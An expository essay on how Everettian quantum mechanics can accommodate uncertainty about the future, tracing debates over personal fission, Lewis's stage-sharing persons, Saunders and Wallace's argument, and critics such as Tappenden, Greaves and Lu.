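# Personal fission and uncertainty about the future in Everettian quantum mechanics

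## Splitting persons, branching worlds and the problem of probability

In Everettian quantum mechanics, also called the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed it in 1957. In the textbook theory, a measurement makes the quantum state "collapse" at random onto a single outcome. Everett removed this collapse but kept the rest of the theory.

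The resulting theory is deterministic, meaning that the complete state of the world at one time fixes its complete state at every later time. Yet physicists use quantum mechanics mainly to calculate probabilities, and it is hard to see what a probability could be if every outcome is certain to occur. In *Branching and Uncertainty*, the philosophers of physics Simon Saunders and David Wallace (2008) argued that an observer who knows she is about to branch can still be uncertain which outcome she will see. Their argument draws on David Lewis's account of people who split in two.

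### Alice's measurement

Suppose that Alice is about to measure the spin of a particle along the vertical axis. Such a measurement has just two possible results, "up" and "down". Her source emits particles in the state

√(2/3) |↑⟩ + √(1/3) |↓⟩

where |↑⟩ is the state of a particle that is sure to give "up" and |↓⟩ the state of one that is sure to give "down". A weighted sum of this kind is a superposition, and the numbers in front of its terms are amplitudes. The particle is not secretly up or secretly down: a physicist who splits the two components and recombines them finds interference effects that neither component could produce alone.

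Now include Alice and her apparatus in the description, with |ready⟩ for their state beforehand. The symbol ⊗ joins the states of two systems into a state of the pair. Before the measurement the whole is in the state

|ready⟩ ⊗ (√(2/3) |↑⟩ + √(1/3) |↓⟩).

If the apparatus is accurate, a particle in |↑⟩ leads to an Alice who sees "up", and a particle in |↓⟩ leads to an Alice who sees "down". The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, is linear, so a sum of two states evolves into the sum of what each would have become alone. After the measurement the state is therefore

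√(2/3) |Alice sees up⟩ ⊗ |↑⟩ + √(1/3) |Alice sees down⟩ ⊗ |↓⟩.

At this point the textbook theory adds the collapse. Only one term survives, and by the Born rule the probability that a given term survives is the square of its amplitude, which is 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* explains the problem with collapse. An apparatus is a physical system like any other, so it should follow the deterministic equation, and the textbook theory contains no account of what makes an interaction a "measurement" that suspends the equation. Everettians keep applying the equation, so both terms remain.

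Neither Alice notices the other because of decoherence. Air molecules and light scatter differently off an apparatus that reads "up" and one that reads "down", so the surroundings quickly take on a different state in each term. Interference between the terms then becomes negligible, and each evolves as if the other were absent. *Everettian quantum mechanics without branching time* (Wilson 2012) cites figures from the physicist Wojciech Zurek that put the time this takes in simple models on the order of 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A branch is a part of the quantum state that has become independent in this way and behaves like a single classical world. Its weight is its squared amplitude.

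Because decoherence is a matter of degree, branches have no sharp boundaries, and there is no exact number of them. Saying that Alice has two branches is therefore a simplification. She sees "up" in many branches, with total weight 2/3, and "down" in many others, with total weight 1/3.

### What could the probability be a probability of?

Alice's physics textbook gives "up" a probability of 2/3. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves 2003) distinguishes two problems for an Everettian who wants to keep that statement. The incoherence problem is how talk of probability can make sense when "up" and "down" are both certain to occur. Solving it still leaves the quantitative problem of why the probabilities should follow the Born rule. If the weights were equal, one might hope to answer this by appeal to symmetry. But Alice's weights are unequal, and someone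 who notes only that each result occurs, with one Alice to see it, would be tempted to give each a probability of one half. Several authors have tried to derive the Born rule, and so the number 2/3, from principles of rational choice, but a reader may still ask what that number measures.

Determinism alone does not rule out probability. Whether it will rain tomorrow may follow from the present state of the atmosphere, but no forecaster knows that state exactly. On the usual account, which Zhonghao Lu spells out in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the probability of rain is a ratio of measures, or roughly sizes, of sets of states. It is the measure of the exact states that fit what the forecaster knows and lead to rain, divided by the measure of all the exact states that fit what the forecaster knows. This probability reflects ignorance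 of a fact that is already settled, and a forecaster who learned the exact state would no longer need it.

The same move is open to a physicist who supplements the quantum state with hidden variables. In the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles have exact positions that no experimenter knows, and these positions determine the result. In collapse theories, the laws themselves are chancy and the future is open. Alice can appeal to neither hidden variables nor chancy laws. She may know the state written above exactly, and Everett's theory has no further variable for her to be ignorant of. The 2/3 does not change as her knowledge of the state improves. In a later survey, *The Everett Interpretation*, Saunders (2021) put the difficulty as a question about credences, the degrees of belief that probabilities are supposed to guide: "degrees of belief in what, exactly?"

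### Parfit's argument from fission

Alice might reply that she is ignorant only about herself, not about the world, because she does not know what *she* will see. This turns a question about physics into one about persons. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace (2003) accordingly treated the conceptual problem of branching as one of identity over time, which is the problem of what Alice can mean by "I will see up" if both successors will exist.

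Philosophers had already been arguing over a case with the same structure, which Derek Parfit brought to prominence in *Personal identity* (1971). Surgeons divide a person's brain and transplant each half into a new body. Two people wake up, both with the original's memories, character and plans. There seem to be three answers to the question of what has happened to the original person, and a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) sets out the case against each.

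She cannot survive as just one of the two, because the halves are alike in everything that bears on survival. People have lived through the destruction of half their brain, and she would plausibly have survived if only one of the transplants had taken place. It would be odd, then, if she did not survive at all, because the success of a second transplant would have killed her. The remaining answer, that she survives as both, conflicts with the transitivity of identity. If each of the two people who wake up were identical to the original, they would be identical to each other, but they are distinct, since they can move to different cities and never meet.

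Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. The original person's relation to each of the two later people contains everything worth having in ordinary survival, even if the best description is that neither of them is her. *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) defines the two components of this psychological relation, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness comes in degrees and consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Continuity is an overlapping chain of sufficiently strong links of this kind. A person can stand in this relation to two later people at once, even though she cannot be identical to both.

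### Lewis's two people who share a past

Lewis agreed with Parfit about the importance of psychological continuity but wanted to keep the common-sense view that what matters is identity. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), he reconciled the two by arguing that two people are present even before the fission. On his account, a person is a continuant, the whole series of her momentary stages from birth to death. In a case of fission, two such series share their early stages and later diverge, as two roads may share a stretch before separating.

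Lewis's account uses two relations between stages. Two stages are I-related if and only if some continuant contains both. The R-relation is Parfit's psychological continuity and connectedness. Lewis held that the two relations coincide. On his view, a person is a set of stages that are all R-related to one another, and no stage outside the set is R-related to every stage in it.

The two continuants share a stage S, and each has its own later stage, S₁ or S₂. S is R-related to both S₁ and S₂, but S₁ and S₂ are not R-related to each other. So there are two maximal series, one consisting of S and S₁ and the other of S and S₂. The I-relation is not transitive, since it holds between S₁ and S and between S and S₂, but not between S₁ and S₂. Identity between persons is still transitive, because the two continuants were never identical.

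One objection is that only one person seems to have walked into the operating theatre. Lewis replied that we ordinarily count people by identity at a time, so two continuants count as one on Monday if they share their Monday stage. In the same sense, someone who crosses a stretch of tarmac shared by two roads has crossed one road. *The Paradox of Fission* (Moyer 2007) defends this reply at length.

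Parfit objected to Lewis's account with a case in which one of the two continuants, C₁, dies soon after the fission while the other, C₂, lives on for decades. C₁'s stage before the fission is R-related to all of C₂'s later stages, so on Lewis's account C₁ has what matters. But those later stages belong to C₂, and Parfit asked whether this was not "the wrong person".

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that the shared stage does the thinking for both continuants. It cannot want one thing on behalf of C₁ and another on behalf of C₂, because it has only one thought for both. If they know they will divide, their desire to survive must be plural, and it can be weak (let at least one of us survive) or strong (let all of us survive). The strong desire is disappointed, for C₂ as much as for C₁. Yet C₂ clearly has what matters in survival, so Lewis concluded that what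 counts is mainly the weak desire, which is satisfied. If they do not know they will divide, and think "let me survive", the word "me" presupposes a single person and so refers to neither of them, unless it refers to the stage itself.

This answers Parfit's objection to Lewis but creates a problem for anyone who wants to use Lewis's account in physics. If the shared stage cannot desire survival on behalf of C₁ alone, it is not obvious how it could wonder about the future on behalf of C₁ alone. Saunders and Wallace had to alter Lewis's account here.

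### Alice-up and Alice-down

Saunders compared branching to fission in *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* (1998). In *Space-Time and Probability* (2001), he remarked that a person about to become two can hardly expect the two to think in tandem afterwards, and he held that one can speak of probability even if there is no fact about which of them that person will be. At that stage he thought of an individual as localised in time, as he said in an August 2001 postscript to the earlier paper, where he also noted that Lewis's account of persons allows for shared stages.

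The translation is easy with Lewis's continuants in place of momentary individuals, and Lu gives it in detail for an observer with equal weights. Before the measurement there is one stage, in which Alice is ready. Afterwards there are two, one in which she sees "up" and one in which she sees "down". Alice-up is the continuant made up of the ready stage and the "up" stage, and Alice-down is the continuant made up of the ready stage and the "down" stage. Until the measurement, no physical fact about the present distinguishes them, because they share the same present stage.

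The Everettian case differs from the surgical one in two ways. First, Lewis regarded stage-sharing as a pathology confined to science fiction, but an Everettian must expect it all the time, so Alice's present stage belongs to an enormous number of continuants rather than two. Second, nothing in the fission story corresponds to weight, since there is one Alice-up and one Alice-down whether the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 or 1/2 each. Lewis's account of persons may help with the incoherence problem, but it does not address the quantitative problem.

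### Overlap and divergence

Entire worlds can also overlap, as persons do in Lewis's account of fission, but Lewis held that worlds diverge instead. Two worlds overlap if they literally share their early history, so that a single Alice-stage is part of both. They diverge if they are exactly alike up to some time but share no parts, in which case there are two Alices from the beginning, perfect duplicates, each in her own world.

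Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one, so he had to say whether they branch or diverge. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), in a passage that Wilson quotes in full, he chose divergence. His example was a sea fight that may or may not happen tomorrow. If both futures are equally mine, he wrote, "it is nonsense to wonder which way it will be", because it will be both ways, yet people do wonder.

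In Alice's case, the argument is that under overlap her present stage is part of both an up-world and a down-world. "The result will be up" is true relative to one and false relative to the other, and there is no non-relative fact about the result for her to be ignorant of. Under divergence, there are two Alices, each with exactly one future. Their worlds match in every detail so far, so neither can tell from the inside which world she is in, and each can sensibly wonder what she will see.

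Lewis allowed that worlds could overlap. He said their inhabitants would be badly deceived in how they think about the future, but that this was no problem for us. As Saunders (2010) pointed out in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, this begs the question against Everett, because if the theory is true and its worlds overlap, we are all among the deceived. Saunders and Wilson have since argued that the mathematics leaves room to read Everett's worlds as diverging. But in 2008 Saunders and Wallace still assumed overlap, which Lewis thought left nothing to wonder about, and they used his own theory of persons to argue that people in overlapping worlds can be uncertain about the future.

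Before the measurement, Alice knows the quantum state and the equation that governs it. She knows that there will be an Alice who sees "up" and an Alice who sees "down", and with what weights. The only thing she might not know is which of these people she is, and for now they share a single body and every thought. Can she be uncertain of anything?

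## The argument that one speaker before the split is two

Saunders and Wallace answered that she can. On their account, two people already exist before the measurement, and neither can tell which of the two she is. If Alice says "I don't know which result I will see" while setting up the apparatus, two people say it with the same mouth, and what each says is true.

### The premises

Applied to Alice, the argument runs as follows.

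1. Persons are continuants. Alice-up and Alice-down are therefore two persons, who share all their stages until the measurement.
2. A thought or utterance belongs to a continuant at a time, not to the stage that exists at that time.
3. So a single sound from a shared stage expresses two utterances, one by each continuant.
4. "I" refers to whoever makes the utterance.
5. What a person thinks and believes at a time depends only on what her stage is like at that time.
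6. So "I will see up" is true when Alice-up says it and false when Alice-down says it, and neither can work out which of these utterances is her own.
7. So each speaks truly when she says that she does not know which outcome she will see.

Lewis held that persons are continuants, but Saunders and Wallace disagreed with him about who has the thoughts. They assigned each thought to a pair ⟨C, S⟩, where C is a continuant and S is one of its stages. If someone never divides, only one continuant contains S, and the rule agrees with ordinary practice. Alice's present stage S belongs to two continuants, Alice-up and Alice-down, so ⟨Alice-up, S⟩ and ⟨Alice-down, S⟩ are different pairs.

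The claim that belief depends only on the stage comes from Wallace's earlier statement of the argument, quoted at length in Paul Tappenden's *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis* (2007). Because the two Alices have the same stage, neither could notice or remember anything that would tell her which one she is. Wallace added that they lack no "propositional knowledge", only "something more indexical". Indexicals are words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. A hiker with a perfect map of the forest lacks this kind of knowledge if she doesn't know where she is on it.

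One brain state can contain two thoughts without contradiction, provided that what a thought is about can depend on whose thought it is. Twins who both think "I am hungry" could be in exactly the same state of mind, and each would still be thinking about herself. But twins have two brains, and Lewis denied that one brain could give two people separate thoughts about themselves.

### Lewis's objection

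Lewis had told Parfit that the short-lived C₁ and the long-lived C₂ cannot each want "himself" to survive, because they share a single thought. Saunders and Wallace replied, "True enough if there is only one thought." If there are two, each wants himself to survive. C₂ will get his wish and C₁ will not, but neither knows which wish is his.

Lewis had considered something close to this reply. He had argued elsewhere that to desire something is to want to have a certain property. Two people can both want to have the property of surviving, and each then wants his own survival. C₁ and C₂ might seem able to do the same. Lewis answered that in his theory the subject who wants the property is a stage. S would have to want to be such that "the unique continuant of which it is a stage survives". A shared stage cannot have that property, because it is a stage of more than one continuant.

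The two sides therefore agree about what happens in fission but disagree about whether the stage or the continuant does the thinking. One reason to say the stage does is that the thinking happens now, in one brain. A reason to favour the continuant is that Alice can truly say "I was born in Leeds", which seems false of anything that exists only for a moment this afternoon. However, there is a way to let a stage say this truly too.

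### Two Alices or a single stage

Theodore Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, argued that we are stages. He adapted Lewis's theory of possibility, in which "Alice could have been blonde" is true because some other possible world contains a blonde person similar enough to Alice to count as her counterpart. Sider treats the past and future the same way. "Alice was born in Leeds" is true because the present stage, which is Alice, has an earlier counterpart who was born there, and "Alice will see up" is true if she has a later counterpart who sees "up".

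In a spin measurement, some of Alice's later counterparts see "up" and others see "down". As Tappenden (2008) spelled out in *Identity and uncertainty in Everett's multiverse*, she will see "up" and she will see "down", but no single person will see both. In his words, "she will be each person seeing each outcome". The table compares the two accounts for an Alice who knows the physics.

| Said before the measurement | Alice-up | Alice-down | Alice as a single stage |
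|---|---|---|---|
| "I will see up" | true | false | true |
| "I will see down" | false | true | true |
| "I will see up or down" | true | true | true |
| "I will see both" (as one person with two results in view) | false | false | false |
| "I will see up, and I will see down" | false | false | true |
| "I don't know whether I will see up" | true | true | false |

For each of the two Alices, exactly one of "I will see up" and "I will see down" is true, as we expect for someone with one future. Wilson (2011), in *Macroscopic Ontology in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, counted this among the proposal's attractions, since it preserves the principle that every proposition about the future is either true or false. The single stage, by contrast, knows that she will see "up" and knows that she will see "down", so she has nothing left to wonder about.

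The two columns are a simplification. Since branches have no exact number, there is no fact about how many utterances Alice's one sound expresses.

### From persons to whole worlds

Suppose Alice's apparatus includes a counter that clicks if the result is "up" and stays silent if it is "down". The sentence "The counter will click" contains no "I", and Alice could set the apparatus on a timer and die before it runs. All her stages would come before the branching, so they would form a single continuant, and there would be no Alice-up or Alice-down. If we count speakers by counting continuant persons, only one speaker says "The counter will click", and nothing makes her remark true rather than false. Yet she seems as uncertain about the click as someone who will live to hear it.

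A July 2008 blog post, *Branching time (x-post from TnT)*, makes this point with a more extreme case: an agent who exists only for an instant, knows everything that happens on every branch, and knows exactly where she is in the structure. She could still have some degree of belief that there will be a sea battle, and ignorance about who she is could not explain it. The post claims that we are all in her position with regard to the far future.

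Saunders and Wallace answered this by extending the argument from persons to "worlds as wholes". On the extended view, a speaker inhabits one complete world that runs from the big bang to the end of time. A commenter on the post who signed as Alastair, and who had discussed the matter with both men, explained that the account covers tables and hedgehogs as well as people. When someone says that there will be a sea battle in the year 3000, some of the speakers inhabit worlds with the battle and others inhabit worlds without it. Each has said something true or false, and none of them knows which.

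Wilson describes the resulting view as identifying an everyday object with an ordered pair of a part of a world and the whole world. For the Alice who dies before the measurement, the pairs are ⟨her stages, the click-world⟩ and ⟨her stages, the silent world⟩. These are two speakers, even though they share all their stages.

The extension to whole worlds makes the argument general enough for physics, but it weakens the support from Lewis. He counted two people in fission because there are two series of stages, whereas the dying Alices share every stage. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Müller (2010), in *Branching with Uncertain Semantics*, welcomed the step to whole worlds and considered the discussion of personal fission beside the point. Saunders and Wallace called it "somewhat natural" to attribute two sets of thoughts when persons branch and "entirely natural" when worlds do. Wallace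 also had another reason to count one dying woman as two speakers, which anyone who does not find this natural would need.

### The argument from charity

Wallace's argument is about how words get their meanings. An interpreter of an unknown language has to work out what its words mean from the circumstances in which people use them. Other things being equal, she should prefer an interpretation that makes most of what they say true. For example, she should suspect a translation that makes speakers wrong every time they mention rain. Philosophers call this the principle of charity and associate it with W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson.

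In *Language use in a branching Universe* (2005), Wallace considered what tensed sentences would mean if branching were a physical fact about our world. If Everett was right, the world has branched for as long as there have been people, so everyone who ever said "I'm not sure how this will turn out" learned and used those words in a branching world. An interpreter who concludes that all these people were mistaken has probably misread them. Saunders and Wallace therefore looked for rules that make "our actual extant, ordinary talk of ignorance and uncertainty" true, and they found such rules by treating one sound as many utterances.

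Charity does not by itself favour many speakers, because stage theory also offers an interpretation of what people say. Tappenden made this point against Wallace, and argued that Wallace would need claims about personal identity to rule out stage theory, which would make the argument from charity depend more on metaphysics than Wallace had acknowledged.

The table suggests an answer that requires little metaphysics. If charity means making accepted sentences true and rejected ones false, Saunders and Wallace do better here. Experimenters reject "I will see up, and I will see down", which is false for both Alice-up and Alice-down but true for the single stage. Experimenters who know the physics also say that they do not know what they will see, which is true only if there are two speakers.

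They can also keep the ordinary belief that Alice spoke only once. Alice-up and Alice-down each made one remark, so each can truly say "I said it once". The doubling appears only when someone describes what the worlds have in common, and Saunders and Wallace held that such a description requires technical terms such as "temporal part".

The conclusion is still modest. Alastair commented that the opponents are people who reject Everett's theory because they think it allows no coherent account of uncertainty about the future. One workable interpretation is enough to answer them, even if others exist.

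### Does "I" pick out one Alice?

Tappenden was willing to accept that the speakers are persons rather than stages. But he objected to inferring that "I" in an utterance refers to Alice-up from the fact that Alice-up makes the utterance, because who makes an utterance and what its words refer to are separate questions.

Tappenden's examples begin with René, a man who never branches. René looks at an apple and says "That apple is green". His body then stands in a suitable relation to a stage of an apple, and since that stage is part of only one apple, he has referred to that apple. If he says "This is my body", "this" refers to the body that the sound comes from, and again the body-stage is part of only one body. Tappenden argued that "I" must also refer by way of the body, because nothing else shows which person is speaking.

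Before Alice's measurement, the same procedure leads to a body-stage that is part of two long-lasting bodies. Nothing makes Alice-up's "this" refer to her own body rather than to Alice-down's, so nothing makes her "I" refer to herself. Tappenden concluded that "I am either Alice-up or Alice-down, but I don't know which" is unintelligible, like "That is green" when the speaker has indicated nothing in particular, and does not express ignorance. In the published version of the paper, Tappenden (2008) claimed only that a central assumption of the argument is questionable and needs further support.

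Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Saunders and Wallace reply*, found the demand for a mechanism hard to understand. They had stated which person each "I" refers to, and they saw no truth about the word beyond what its observable use fixes. They remarked that they had also provided no mechanism to connect the predicate "is a hatstand" to hatstands.

For readers who want more than this, they added that a world, as they use the term, is a four-dimensional thing that does not branch. Inside the up-world, Alice's sound comes from one body with one future, and whatever account of reference works for René works there too. They thought Tappenden seemed to want a link at a deeper level, in the physical stuff the worlds share. But the everyday notion of an event does not apply at that level, because even a lightning flash lasts long enough for decoherence to produce countless billions of branch segments.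 If reference required a causal link in the underlying quantum fields, it would be an open question whether anyone had ever referred to anything, which they took as a reason to drop the requirement.

They also accused Tappenden of begging the question, because he treated branching as a strange new case to which the usual rules might not extend. But all our evidence about reference comes from this world, so if Everett was right, it is evidence about a branching world.

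The reply deals with the charge of unintelligibility, because a rule that assigns a speaker to every pair of a sound and a world is definite. The argument from charity also gives some reason to think that people's usage conforms to this rule. But the reply works with stages as they are within one world, whereas the original argument began with a stage that two persons share. Tappenden (2010) concluded in *Varieties of Divergence* that Saunders and Wallace did not want overlapping persons after all.

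### Truth at a moment and on a history

Belnap and Müller agreed that branching is compatible with uncertainty, but complained that they could not find the semantic rules that Saunders and Wallace had promised. They thought that a semantics for a mathematical theory should itself be mathematically exact. They proposed using branching time, a framework that logicians had developed to make sense of statements about an open future.

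The framework starts with a set of moments and a relation "earlier than". Moments can have several alternative futures but only one past. More exactly, if two different moments are both earlier than a third, one of the two is earlier than the other. A history is a complete path through the tree, that is, a set of moments that are all ordered one after another and to which no further moment can be added. In a simplified version of Alice's measurement, m₀ is the moment before it, m₁ is the moment of an "up" result, m₂ is a later moment on the same side, and m₁′ is the moment of a "down" result. There are two histories:

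h = {m₀, m₁, m₂} and h′ = {m₀, m₁′}.

A sentence is true or false relative to a moment and a history through that moment. "The result will be up" is true at ⟨m, h⟩ if "The result is up" is true at some later moment on h. At m₀ it is therefore true on h and false on h′. A sentence is *settled true* at a moment if it is true there on every history through that moment. At m₀, "The result will be up or down" is settled true, while "The result will be up" is neither settled true nor settled false.

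Belnap and Müller warned against shortening "settled true" to "true". If Alice bets on "up", she is not betting that the matter is already settled. In their example, Sarah predicts "up" at m₀. At m₂, after an "up" result, Bill says that it was settled at m₀ that the result would be "up". He is wrong, because h′, on which the result is not "up", also passes through m₀. Jack correctly says that it is now settled that Sarah's prediction was true, since h is the only history through m₂ and her prediction was true at m₀ on h.

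Moment–history pairs closely resemble the pairs ⟨C, S⟩, as Belnap and Müller noted. But in their framework Sarah makes a single utterance, whose truth is relative to a history. They rejected the idea that an utterance has its own history, because they thought this would single out one branch as the real future, while Everett's theory treats all branches alike. That worry seems misplaced if every history has its own utterance, which is how Alastair understood Saunders and Wallace. Belnap and Müller's other reason is harder to answer. They argued that an utterance is a concrete event at a moment, and that such an event cannot determine a single course of history "up to and beyond the death of the sun".

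Their framework leaves open what Sarah is doing when she asserts a sentence that is not yet settled. Belnap and his colleagues had earlier proposed that she takes on a commitment, and will be vindicated on the histories with "up" and impugned on those with "down". Wilson objected that hoping, suspecting and intending would each need a separate account of this kind. Hoping that your team will win tomorrow would then be a different sort of attitude from hoping that it won yesterday when you have not heard the score, but they seem to be the same sort.

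The two proposals also differ in what they mean by uncertainty. For Belnap and Müller, a situation is objectively uncertain if it has several outcomes that are each possible but not possible together. An Everettian can say this of a single history, though not of the whole tree, in which both outcomes occur. Under their rules, no one can know at m₀ what is not yet settled at m₀, so Alice could know everything there is to know and the result would still be uncertain. Saunders and Wallace wanted Alice to be uncertain in a stronger sense. On their view, "I will see up" is already true or already false when each Alice says it before the measurement, and she does not know which.

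## Whether there is any fact to be uncertain about

A rule of meaning can make it true for Alice to say "I don't know which result I will see". It is a further question whether there is anything she fails to know. Critics argue that there is not:

1. To be uncertain is to be ignorant of some fact.
2. Alice knows every fact about the branching, and no further fact settles which successor is she.
3. So Alice is not uncertain.

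Most defenders of uncertainty attack premise 2. Tappenden, once a critic of Saunders and Wallace, now rejects premise 1.

### Expecting each result

In 1998 Saunders argued by elimination that Alice should be uncertain about her future. She cannot expect oblivion, because having two successors hardly amounts to death. She cannot expect to be both of them, because they do not share a mind, and nobody knows what it would be like to anticipate seeing incompatible results at once. So she must expect to be one of them, without knowing which.

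Greaves replied that Alice can expect each result without expecting both together. She started from two assumptions she shared with Saunders and Wallace. One is reductionism about personal identity, the view that facts about who is the same person as whom consist in causal and structural connections between person-stages. The other is that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Given these assumptions, a full account of the connections does not leave out a further fact about which successor Alice *really* becomes.

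Greaves explained "will" in much the same way as Sider, so an informed Alice knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down". Greaves added that people should expect with certainty whatever they know they will see, which leaves Alice with nothing to be uncertain about.

Saunders could answer that Alice should feel certain only of what all her successors will experience. She could then be sure of seeing one definite result, though there would be no fact about which one. Greaves denied that this amounts to uncertainty. A physicist who knows an electron's quantum state, and knows that the electron has no exact position, is not uncertain about where it is. She rejects the question of where it is because it presupposes an exact position. The question "What will Alice's one successor see?" likewise presupposes, falsely, that Alice has just one successor.

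If quantum states collapse, Premise 1 still allows people to be uncertain. Greaves treated future facts as just as real as present ones, so a collapse theorist can say there is already a fact about tomorrow's result, even though today's physical state does not determine it. An Everettian cannot say this about a single result. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) likewise concludes that in Everett's theory there is no fact about which outcome a measurement has.

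The argument does not depend on quantum mechanics. Suppose surgeons divide Alice's brain and give one of the two resulting people a card marked "up" and the other one marked "down". If Alice knows the whole plan, it is hard to say what she could still be uncertain about.

### Ismael's concession

In *Uncertainty and probability for branching selves*, the philosopher of physics Peter Lewis (2006) argued that uncertainty cannot be the basis of Everettian probability. Before the measurement, any uncertainty is spurious, because an informed Alice expects each successor and there is no unknown result. Afterwards, a successor who has not yet looked at the dial is genuinely uncertain, but it is too late to make a prediction.

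Jenann Ismael had claimed that people in an Everettian universe can be genuinely uncertain about the future. She withdrew the claim in her *Replies to Peter Lewis* (2005), written for a conference session on his paper. She agreed that in a world that literally branches, "there is nothing, pre-measurement, to be uncertain about".

In earlier work, Ismael explained why Alice cannot be uncertain about the result before branching. Alice knows that there will be an "up" result somewhere. To be uncertain, she would have to single out one later result and wonder whether *that* one will be "up", but nothing in her present situation singles one out. Only a successor, looking back from inside a branch, can speak of "the result here". Ismael therefore proposed treating Born probabilities as degrees of surprise, which she described as the backward-looking counterpart of expectation.

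She conceded the point only for literal branching. If branching is only a metaphor and Alice's world was always separate from the others, "here" picks out one world even before the measurement.

### The amnesiac in the library

One reply to premise 2 is that Alice lacks indexical knowledge, like the hiker who has a perfect map but does not know where she is on it. Saunders illustrated this with the philosopher John Perry's case of a man with amnesia who is lost in the library at Stanford. He could read every book there, including his own biography, without realising that the biography is about him. If someone told him "You are this man", he would learn something, even if the books had left nothing out.

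Alice, however, does not have amnesia, a difficulty Saunders raised himself. If she is only a momentary thing, she knows exactly where she is in the quantum state, in front of an apparatus that has not yet run. Her successors report different things because they are at different places in the state, but they know nothing about *her* position that she does not know.

The situation changes if a person is more than a momentary thing. Saunders proposed representing a person at a time by a pair (β, |α⟩), where β is a momentary configuration, roughly the arrangement of matter that makes up the person's body, and |α⟩ is a whole history that includes it. Let U be the history in which Alice is ready and then sees "up", and D the one in which she is ready and then sees "down". Before the measurement there are two Alices, (ready, U) and (ready, D). Each can know the full quantum state without knowing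 whether her own history is U or D.

On this account, when Alice reads the dial she learns something she could not have calculated in advance. The records up to that moment are the same in U and D, so any calculation from them would give the same answer in both.

Saunders presented the proposal as a rule about what the word "person" refers to, not as a discovery about the nature of persons. But he accepted that it would misdescribe Alice's situation if U and D overlapped, because someone who believes that she is in both worlds cannot also wonder which one she is in. He therefore tried to show that Everett's worlds need not overlap. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) raises the same puzzle about how two later observers who both have temporal parts on a single trunk can be uncertain, at that stage, about where they are.

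### One past or two identical ones

Ignore all branching except Alice's. The complete quantum state is then

|Ω⟩ = |U⟩ + |D⟩

where |U⟩ and |D⟩ represent the two whole histories. The squared length of |U⟩ is 2/3 and that of |D⟩ is 1/3, and the two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. This way of writing the theory is called the Heisenberg picture. In the more familiar Schrödinger picture the state changes over time, and one vector before the measurement develops into a sum of two afterwards, which looks like a fork in a tree. Saunders thought that physicists could use either image and that neither was the uniquely correct one.

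Two things overlap if they have a part in common, but there was no agreed theory of what it means for one vector to be part of another. Saunders defined a branch vector |ε⟩ as part of |ε′⟩ if they are the same, or if adding to |ε⟩ a non-zero branch vector orthogonal to it gives |ε′⟩. By this definition |U⟩ and |D⟩ are both parts of |Ω⟩ but have no part in common, so the two worlds diverge.

Saunders admitted that the definition does not settle whether Alice is uncertain. The history that stops when she is ready has the vector |U⟩ + |D⟩, which has both |U⟩ and |D⟩ as parts. Someone who represents the present Alice by this sum will conclude that she overlaps with both successors and has nothing to be uncertain about. Saunders replied that we could do the same with worlds that everyone agrees are separate, by taking a person to be a set of worlds that match so far. He expected few metaphysicians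 to take this seriously, because it makes nonsense of much of what we say.

Wilson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Physicists can write a history as a sequence of projection operators, each standing for a property of a system at a certain time. Alice's two histories, ⟨ready, up⟩ and ⟨ready, down⟩, both contain the operator for "ready". The calculations are the same whether that operator stands for one particular instance of being ready or for a type. If it stands for a particular instance, the two worlds share that instance and so overlap, but if it stands for a type, each world can have its own instance, just as two copies of a novel each have their own first page.

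Wilson granted that overlap is more economical, since it requires fewer instances, but he thought the trouble it causes for ordinary thought about the future outweighs this advantage. The physicist David Deutsch had added an infinite set of universes to the theory in 1985. Wilson said his own view differs from Deutsch's because it changes only what the theory's existing symbols stand for.

Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, used divergence to answer Greaves's claim that observers who know both the state of the universe and their own location in it cannot be uncertain. If worlds diverge, Alice does not know her own location. Someone who did know would have no uncertainty left, but Wilson pointed out that the same is true in a single world with chancy laws for someone who knows how every chance event will turn out.

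Lu notes that Wallace, by contrast, came to think there is no meaningful difference between overlap and divergence. The reasoning starts from the idea that people and worlds are patterns in the quantum state. A later pattern is "the same" as an earlier one if the earlier largely caused the later and a series of gradually changing patterns connects them. This kind of sameness is approximate and sometimes breaks down, so there is no hidden fact about whether the pattern in front of the apparatus is one Alice or two identical ones.

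If Wallace is right, David Lewis cannot use overlap to show that it makes no sense for Alice to wonder about her future, and Wilson cannot give her something to wonder about by choosing divergence.

### Lu's dilemma

Lu set aside the question of what Alice's words refer to and asked how many mental states she has before the measurement.

Suppose that Alice has only one present stage. Then saying that two persons are present just means that this stage can be combined with later ones in two ways. Her thought "Which one am I?" belongs to Alice-up if we combine the present stage with the later stage that sees "up", and to Alice-down if we combine it with the other. Alice has not overlooked a fact that would decide between these descriptions, because the choice between them is ours.

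Suppose instead that Alice's one brain supports two mental states, A and B, which are exactly alike. Then there is a fact about which of them is having a given thought. But something must also make A continue as the Alice who sees "up" and B as the Alice who sees "down", rather than the reverse. Lu required that any two physically identical universes agree about who is the same person as whom. Since A and B depend on the same brain, nothing physical distinguishes them, so a physically identical universe could have their connections to the later Alices swapped. This would violate Lu's requirement. If the connections were a matter of chance, they could also differ between physically identical universes.

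If a defender gave each mind a physical label that determines its successor, the label would be a hidden variable, which Everettians wanted to do without. It would also seem to constrain what Alice can do, because a label that fixes what she will see in a vertical spin measurement doesn't determine her successor if she decides at the last moment to measure the spin along another axis.

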